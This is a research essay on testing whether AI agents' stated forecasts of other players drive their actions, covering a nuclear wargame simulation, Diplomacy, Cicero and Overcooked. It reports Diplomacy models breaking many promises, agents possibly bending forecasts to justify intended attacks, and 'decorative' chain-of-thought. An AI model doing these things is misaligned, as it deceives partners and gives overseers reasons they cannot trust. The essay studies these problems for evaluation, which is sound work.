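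Some of the worst forecasts relied on an opponent's past behaviour after the situation had changed. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) singles out a forecast that Gemini made late in a deadline game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into full nuclear war. The forecast missed GPT-5.2's choice by 625 points and the final outcome by 900. The 625-point error is the fair measure of the forecast, because nobody could have predicted the accident.

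In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but then forecast another threat. So even a forecast may not follow from the reasoning the model has just written.

#### Did the models act on their forecasts?

Payne argues that the models could not have invented forecasts to justify their decisions, because they wrote the forecasts first. That order does rule out copying a forecast from a written decision. But a model that leans towards escalation may both forecast an attack and launch one, without the forecast influencing its decision. The required explanation doesn't show that the forecast influenced the decision either, since the model wrote it in the same step as the decision and was told to connect the decision to the forecast.

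Payne also notes that the models with better forecasts had better results. Claude had the smallest average miss and won 67% of its games, followed by GPT-5.2 with 50% and Gemini with 33%. With only three models, though, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. Claude also lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

Some evidence points the other way. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and still held back. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate. A player with a strong enough aversion to nuclear war will choose restraint whatever it expects the opponent to do, so we can't tell from those turns whether GPT-5.2 uses its forecasts.

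Payne reports no games with altered forecasts or without the forecasting step, so the effect of the forecasts on the models' actions is unknown. The opponents were language models, not people, and newer versions have replaced all three models.

### Language-model players in Diplomacy

The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* gives a language model the board, a list of legal moves, a private diary and a label for each other power: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. The model updates the labels after each round of talks.

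These labels are easy to read but aren't forecasts of orders. If Italy is "friendly", it might support an attack on Trieste or just stay out of the way. An evaluator could turn the labels into forecasts by counting how often powers with each label attack on the next turn, and then check whether the labels predict attacks better than the board alone.

There is some reason to doubt it, because all but one of the models gave other powers much more hostile labels as they gained supply centres themselves. This could be good judgement, since players do tend to unite against a leader. But a label that mostly follows the model's own supply-centre count contains little information about Italy.

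The researchers also tried changing the prompt for Devstral-Small, a small open model that played all seven powers. More of its orders succeeded when they removed the history of earlier orders. This doesn't establish whether the model was forecasting. A player that forecasts might do worse without the history, since it is the best evidence of how other players behave, but the researchers had noticed that earlier orders influenced models, and they measured whether orders succeeded, not whether the model anticipated anyone. None of the three changes that helped involved the diary or the labels, so these tests don't show what either contributes.

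The study's analysis of promises can help evaluators choose a baseline. Two copies of GPT-4o identified promises that four models made while playing France and judged whether the models' next orders kept them. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral but 66% to 76% of those to give support. A forecaster that assumed the models would keep every promise would therefore usually be right about neutrality and usually wrong about support, so an evaluator should score the two types separately.

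A broken promise of support isn't necessarily a lie, because general-purpose models often write invalid support orders. The GPT-4o judges were also imperfect, agreeing with one another on 84% of 50 test messages.

Some language models that play Diplomacy output orders without a forecast. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a language model to output orders directly in the version of the game without messages. An evaluator would have to treat this model like any other end-to-end policy.

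### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*EnactToM* (2026) measures the gap between predicting others and adapting to them, using matched tasks in which agents have to coordinate. It asks a model questions about what others believe, and separately checks whether the model can complete the task. These are the results on the hard tasks for the two models that answered the questions best:

| Model | Belief questions, average | Tasks completed, average | Belief questions, right in all three runs | Tasks completed in all three runs |
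|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 63.3% | 6.7% | 37.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

All seven models in the study scored zero on the last measure. The gap is large even when both columns use averages, but it doesn't show that the models failed to use the information they had about others, because finishing a task may take many correct steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish only 11% of its tasks, even if its predictions about its partner are always correct.

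Evaluators could test why a model fails a task by putting the correct answers to the belief questions into the prompt. If the model still fails, it probably has trouble planning or carrying out the steps. If it succeeds, its own beliefs about its partners were probably too inaccurate, or it didn't retrieve them while acting.

An agent's stated forecasts can also overstate its ability to anticipate others when the questions are familiar. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that well-known false-belief tests are widely available online with their answers, so most models have probably seen them in training.

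*DialToM* (2026) looks for the same gap by separating retrospective from prospective tasks. But the prospective tasks still test prediction, and a model could accurately forecast how a conversation will continue and then choose a poor reply.

*Position* reports the opposite gap in one model trained to reason, which adapted to its partners better than it predicted them. The paper calls this result puzzling. Perhaps the model had learned which responses work without learning to state its expectations. It might also have found responses that suited several kinds of partner, and so had less need to tell them apart.

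This makes poor stated forecasts weak evidence against anticipation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests using the difference between an agent's predictions and others' behaviour as an indicator of deficient theory of mind. By that measure, a model that adapts well but predicts badly would look deficient. An agent with an erratic partner would also look deficient, unless the evaluator measured how predictable the partner was.

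### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives a model

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led to a model's output. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against writing something that isn't part of their real reasoning and against leaving out something that mattered to the answer. In the Anna example, the model might write that the garrison will leave, even though that prediction had no influence on the attack. Or it might leave out that it attacks every small garrison.

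A stated forecast can be faithful without being accurate. If Anna stays, the forecast was wrong, but it may still have been the real reason for the attack.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step at a time from their written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. It also gave the models only one step to see whether they could still recover the answer. If a model really works through a chain of steps, removing one should often change the answer, and a single step should rarely be enough to recover it.

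The results varied widely by model and task. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, and a single step alone was almost never enough to produce the answer. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, removing a step changed the answer only 24% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics, the figure was 54%. But most of the models wrote reasoning that the paper calls "decorative" because the steps had little effect on the answer. On a sentiment task, Grok-4's reasoning was less faithful with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

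A model's answer may also stay the same because the model can work out the missing step again from the question, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one.

These tasks also differ from predicting what a person will do and then choosing a move. In arithmetic, a later step often needs the result of an earlier one, but a model can attack Anna's garrison without any forecast, much as it can classify a film review as positive without writing out why. So we can't infer from o4-mini's good results in mathematics whether it would use a stated forecast in Diplomacy. With so much variation between models and tasks, an evaluator has to test the specific agent on the kind of decision it will make.

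### Testing a stated forecast

The evaluator should first get a forecast that is easy to score. If the prompt asks for probabilities over a fixed list of actions, instead of a sentence or a single choice, the evaluator can use the same scoring rules and baselines as for Cicero. Payne's forecasts allow only a rough check of whether the models were right more often when they reported high confidence. Because a model's answers vary between runs, it also helps to ask several times and average the probabilities.

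The next test is to edit the forecast and see whether the action changes accordingly. The evaluator takes a saved turn on which the best action depends on the forecast, replaces the forecast, and samples the model's action many times. The evaluator should also rewrite the supporting reasons to match. Otherwise, the text may give three sentences on why Anna will leave, followed by a 10% chance that she will, and the model may reasonably base its action on the sentences instead of the number.

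A reworded version with the same meaning shows how much the edit itself matters. Here are invented results for two agents:

| Forecast in the prompt | Agent A attacks | Agent B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Anna leaves, 80% | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Same forecast in new words | 79 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Changed: Anna leaves, 10% | 31 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Agent A clearly responds to the written forecast. Agent B's attacks drop by 3 between the second and third rows, which is half the standard error of the difference. Agent B may be attacking for other reasons, or it may have reread Anna's messages and rejected the new forecast.

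Even Agent A might follow any confident statement in its prompt, since the models that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed advice they could recognise as bad. To test this, the evaluator can present the same 10% prediction as the opinion of an adviser who is usually wrong. If Agent A holds back just as often, its response to the edited forecast is poor evidence that it normally relies on its own predictions.

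The evaluator should also compare play with and without the forecasting step. Removing the step leaves the model with less text to reason in, so a fairer comparison replaces the forecast with an equally long passage about something else, such as the agent's own supply centres. If the agent plays worse with this passage, the content of the forecasts probably helps. If it plays equally well, the model may not be using its forecasts, or it may anticipate other players without writing its predictions down.

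Evaluators can also test whether the agent adjusts its forecasts to suit its plans, by giving a second copy of the model the same information and asking it only to forecast, not to move. Suppose that on the turns when the agent goes on to attack, it gives Anna an average 80% chance of leaving, while the copy gives her 55%, and she leaves 56% of the time. The agent has probably raised its forecasts to fit the attack it was already inclined to make. Without the copy's forecasts, an evaluator would see that the agent's were too high but might wrongly blame a poor understanding of Anna.

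### The case for asking anyway

A stated forecast can be useful even if it is an unreliable guide to why an agent acted. Evaluators can get one from a closed model whose activations they can't inspect. It also helps them work out what went wrong after a loss. If the agent expected Anna to stay and she left, its prediction was wrong, but if it expected her to leave and still didn't prepare, the mistake was in how it acted. The forecast also comes with reasons, which an evaluator can compare with what Anna wrote.

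The experiments with written hypotheses suggest that the forecasts can also improve the agent. Those gains came from checking predictions against what happened, so an agent whose forecasts nobody checks might not benefit in the same way.

The main objection is that asking for a forecast can change how the agent behaves. A model may predict Anna's plans well when prompted to, yet never consider them when it plays without that prompt. The forecast scores then measure only what the model can do when asked. Evaluators should test the version that people will use.

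Designers can make the move depend more on the forecast by limiting what the model sees when it chooses. If it receives the board and the forecast but none of Anna's messages, those messages can influence the move only through the forecast. The agent may play worse without them, because they contain other useful information. A long written forecast could also pass on information unrelated to what Anna will do. A short list of probabilities can carry much less of it, and an agent that uses such a list to choose its moves is much closer to Cicero.

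## Choosing between a separate predictor and an end-to-end policy

Published experiments with people provide little evidence of how much playing strength an agent loses when it must rely on a separate forecast, because most of them compare agents trained with different partners, not agents with and without a predictor.

### Cooking with people

In Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both get the same reward. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of the games to train a model to imitate human players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained two other agents without human data, one by self-play and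 the other in a population of agents.

Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Those other agents had developed rigid habits. For example, in one kitchen the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for its partner to serve from that pot while the partner filled the other.

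Carroll and colleagues used the clone only to choose the partner's moves during training. The finished agent runs without the clone, so it is an end-to-end policy like the agents it was compared with. An evaluator can score the clone's predictions but can't tell from the score what the agent expects its partner to do.

The researchers also built a planner that does consult a human model during play, and tested it with simulated humans in two kitchens. It played well with an exact model of its partner, but with a model cloned from different games it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The reinforcement-learning agent performed better under the same kind of mismatch. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches, and it favors the end-to-end policy. However, to save computation, the planner used a deterministic human model, which predicted a single action with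 certainty. Cicero spreads its forecast over up to 35 combinations of orders, which should make it less fragile.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no human model. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96. These partners had different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, because their seeds differed, and the early versions were clumsier.

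In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human clone. Leaving out the clumsy partners and training only with the finished versions cut deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 per game in tests with a simulated human.

The human clone used to train the rival agent was probably weak, however, because it learned from only half of 25 recorded games, spread over five kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play might not beat an agent trained with a better clone. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the clone in the 2019 experiment helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, an explanation that Carroll and colleagues had considered and thought unlikely.

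### Good coordination without a model of the person

The Fictitious Co-Play agent divided its cooking between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while its rivals strongly preferred one pot. A policy that always uses both pots will suit most partners without predicting what they will do. This agent had a memory, so it might have learned about its partner during a game, but we can't tell from the number of soups whether it did.

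An end-to-end policy can fail with a partner whose preferences differ from those of its training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and spoiled the person's soups by producing worthless mixtures. Its training partners had all pursued the same reward, so none had a reason to insist on tomatoes. The proposed solution is to add partners with such preferences to the training pool, which still doesn't require the agent to forecast anything.

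*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) creates variety more deliberately, by training partners that score badly with one another. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agent, CoMeDi, was the only one of four agents to beat the 3.25 average that people scored with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). When the researchers estimated which convention people were following, one convention had a probability above half in only 2,349 of 5,000 situations (47%). In the rest, CoMeDi had no clear convention to recognise, so it may have done well partly because its training covered many situations.

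It gets harder to supply an agent with varied training partners as tasks grow. If partners differ in five independent habits, each with two options, 32 partners can cover every combination, but 20 such habits have over a million combinations. An agent doesn't need to meet every combination to generalise, but Brown and colleagues think this growth means that training with varied partners can't work for language.

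### Self-play and human data in no-press Diplomacy

In a 2021 study by Bakhtin and colleagues, DORA, which learned Diplomacy without human data, scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot. The researchers also started a similar agent from networks trained on human games and kept the network that proposed its moves fixed during self-play. This agent scored 36.3% against the same opponents.

Those opponents were programs, but the 2022 tournament in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* involved 62 people. Each of its 200 games had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Each program played 50 games:

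| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser tie for some simulated players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to exploit cloned humans | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA had beaten top players in the two-player version, but here it scored only close to an equal share of 14.3%. It finished 14 points behind Diplodocus-High, or 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence for using human data. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot is only 0.7 standard errors, and the researchers acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly separate the two.

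But DORA also has an explicit predictor. Before each move, it calculates a policy for every player, and those policies are poor forecasts of people. The tournament shows the value of realistic expectations about people, but not whether those expectations need a separate component.

A direct comparison would need about 400 games per agent to detect a 4-point difference at two standard errors, assuming the same spread of scores. The total of about 800 games is four times as many as in the whole tournament.

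### Recent designs

Newer methods are designed to use less human data or to adapt during play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model, first on simulated players and then on a limited amount of human play, to generate many kinds of partner for an agent to practise with. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adjust to a partner based on the interaction so far. In its human study, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

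A high score with strangers is evidence that an agent like CooT adapts, but it doesn't give an evaluator a forecast to check. Similarly, in the 2025 Overcooked experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues, information about partners appeared in networks that hadn't been trained to predict them. The two-stage language-model agent of 2026 described earlier uses a separate module to predict its partner's next action. Neither study compares otherwise identical agents, with and without a predictor, in play with people.

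### What Cicero's intents leave out

A separate predictor can also limit what an agent is able to plan. Cicero's intents are easy to log and overwrite because they contain only orders for the sender and recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, Cicero models the effect of dialogue only on the current turn's actions and has limited control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. An apology might win back an ally two years later, but Cicero's value-based filter scores it by its likely effect on this turn's orders.

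Cicero does ask questions. In one published example, it writes to France, "What's the plan for Bel?" The dialogue model learned to do this from people, and the planner doesn't calculate when a question is worth asking. To do so, it would have to compare its best result with and without the reply $r$:

$$\sum_r P(r)\max_x\sum_a p(a\mid r)\,u(x,a)\;-\;\max_x\sum_a p(a)\,u(x,a).$$

In the earlier choice between guarding the border and advancing, a 62% chance of attack means Cicero should guard, for an expected score of 0.14. Suppose Cicero could first ask France whether it plans to attack. If France always answered truthfully, Cicero could guard when France planned to attack and advance when it didn't. Advancing would then score 0.18, raising the average to 0.155. Asking would therefore be worth 0.015, about twice the difference in value that activates the filter. If France would deny planning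 an attack in either case, asking would be worth nothing. The planner therefore needs to predict how honest the answer will be as well as what France will do.

Even if France were honest, the filter's score would not include this benefit, because the filter scores each draft with Cicero's own orders held fixed. The benefit of asking comes from Cicero being able to change those orders.

#### Why richer intents are difficult

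Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that specified a tone, focused on certain orders or included a third player's actions. They say such intents are harder to annotate in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to confuse the language model.

Orders are comparatively easy to annotate because the annotation model can learn from the game's record of what each player did. There is no record of why a player asked a question. To label a message as a strategic disclosure, an annotator would have to know what the sender was planning and what the recipient already knew.

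The planner would also have many more options to evaluate. With five tones and four purposes, such as asking or explaining, every set of orders would have 20 versions. Cicero would need to estimate how each version affected the recipient, which its value function can't do because it doesn't take the dialogue as input. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, simulating whole conversations during self-play would have required an extremely large amount of computation.

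Some of those versions would rarely occur in human messages, so the language model would have few examples of how to write them. Cicero already had this problem with hostile plans.

Brown and colleagues also found that the dialogue model was bad at explaining the reasons for a complicated set of orders, and they trained a classifier to catch poor justifications. "Support me into Belgium" may have the same intent whether or not the sender adds a good reason. The value-based filter can rank the version with the reason higher if the dialogue model happens to write it, but the planner can't specify that the message should include one.

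These limits come from describing intents as orders. A designer could build a separate predictor of replies or trust, but would need data to train it and a way to score it.

### Cost and upkeep

Building Cicero took a lot of computing power and expert labour. Brown and colleagues used 256 GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) for the dialogue model and 128 for a model that predicts orders from dialogue. They trained 16 classifiers to catch nonsense, and experts labelled over 3,000 messages to set and test them. In tournament games, the classifiers rejected 53% of draft messages. Much of this work went into making Cicero talk sensibly, so an end-to-end agent that negotiated would need some of it too. The predictor itself requires data from human games, training for the forecasting networks and computation for planning on every turn.

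Predictors for simpler tasks can take much less compute, but they may need more work by hand. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) notes that earlier Overcooked studies had to simplify the game state for their models that imitate human players, because there was too little data to learn from the full state. Carroll and colleagues gave theirs 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion. Someone has to revise that list if the game adds tomato soup. Fictitious Co-Play needs no human data, but it requires the designer to train a population of partners, in runs that took three to eight days.

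A separate predictor is easier to maintain as long as its output format stays the same. If people change their habits, the designer can retrain the predictor on recent games and score it before anyone plays against the updated agent. Other components may still depend on the old habits, as Cicero's value function does. Changing the format is much harder. To add new types of intent, Cicero's team would have had to relabel 12.9 million messages and retrain the networks that use the labels. An end-to-end policy has only one network to retrain, but the evaluator then has to repeat every test, and old probes may no longer work.

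### Will general training make the predictor unnecessary?

Diplomacy's history supports the view that general training eventually beats hand-built structure. Brown and colleagues recount that programs with hand-written reasoning played the game for decades before a network trained to imitate 150,000 human games far surpassed the best of them in the version without dialogue. Some of Cicero's hand-chosen parts, such as the six values of $\lambda$, look like things a larger network could learn. DORA lacked human data, so its failure isn't a good argument against using a single network. Today's language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so such a network could start with human conventions.

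This argument is convincing about performance, and end-to-end agents will probably get better results in the long run. But a buyer can't tell from a higher score what human behavior the agent anticipates. That matters most when mistakes are rare and serious. Suppose a buyer can accept one serious accident in 10,000 encounters. To be 95% confident that an end-to-end agent meets this standard, evaluators would need to observe about 30,000 encounters without an accident, and they would have to repeat the test after each retraining.

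A separate predictor gives evaluators more to test than an end-to-end policy does. They can score its forecasts on recorded encounters between people, where a wrong forecast harms nobody. They can also find the cases where people did something to which the predictor had assigned a very low probability. These tests can reveal a dangerous weakness before trials of the whole agent begin, but they don't replace those trials, since the agent might not act on the forecasts or might meet situations that the records don't contain.

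A separate predictor is hardly worth building for a kitchen game. Mistakes are frequent and do little harm, so a designer can have a few hundred people play with each agent and count the soups they make. The case for a predictor is much stronger when an agent negotiates large contracts or drives near pedestrians. A buyer might then reasonably accept somewhat worse average performance in order to check what the agent expects others to do.

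### Designs in between

A designer can also add a prediction output to an end-to-end policy. In the Anna example, the network would turn the board and messages into activations $h$. One output layer would use $h$ to choose the army's move, and an auxiliary layer would use it to predict Anna's. Training would minimise

$$L = L_{\text{act}} - \beta \log q(a\mid h),$$

where $L_{\text{act}}$ is the usual loss for the network's own moves, $q(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the auxiliary layer gave to what Anna did, and $\beta$ sets the importance of predicting her.

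The evaluator can score $q$ and see how it responds to changed messages. But overwriting $q$ doesn't change the move, because $q$ isn't an input to the layer that outputs the move. Training encourages the network to represent Anna's next move, but not to use that information. To test whether the network uses it, the evaluator would still have to change the activations, although the auxiliary layer's weights suggest which direction to change them in.

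To make the policy rely on the forecast, the designer can train the predictor first, freeze it, and then train a policy that receives only the board and the forecast. Freezing prevents the predictor from learning a private code that helps the policy win. The policy should train with a wide range of forecasts, so that it doesn't respond strangely when an evaluator changes a forecast from 80% to 10%. Like Cicero's planner, the policy can't use anything in the messages that the forecast leaves out.

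*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses a predictor outside the agent to forecast the agent's next moves in Overcooked, rather than the human's, and shows them to the human player as arrows. This may help the player adapt to the agent, and an evaluator can check the arrows against what the agent does. However, the arrows provide no evidence that the agent anticipates the player.

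A separate predictor can also act as a safeguard. The end-to-end policy proposes a move, and the system blocks it if the forecast implies that another move would score higher by more than a set limit. In the border example, when the chance of attack is 62%, advancing has an expected score of 0.130, about 0.01 less than guarding. With a limit of 0.005, the safeguard would block the advance. An evaluator could overwrite the forecast chance of attack and confirm that blocking begins at about 56%.

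These designs allow different checks:

| Design | Can an evaluator score a forecast of the person? | Does overwriting the forecast test whether the agent uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor with a planner | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen predictor feeding a trained policy | Yes | Yes, if the policy trained with varied forecasts |
| Auxiliary output on a shared network | Yes | No, the evaluator has to change activations |
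| Language model that writes a forecast first | Yes | Partly, since the model can also reread the messages |
| End-to-end policy with a safeguard | Yes, the safeguard's | Only for the safeguard |
| End-to-end policy trained with a human clone | Only the clone's | No |
| End-to-end policy alone | No, only a probe's estimate | No |

The safeguard is probably the most practical choice for a buyer who already has an end-to-end agent, because it doesn't require retraining. It can't make the agent better at anticipating what people will do, and it will let through any bad move that it can't identify from its forecast. It may also block good moves when the policy anticipates a person's behaviour better than the predictor does. The buyer can estimate how often this happens by running the safeguard without letting it block anything, then comparing its forecasts with what people did on the turns when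 it would have blocked a move.
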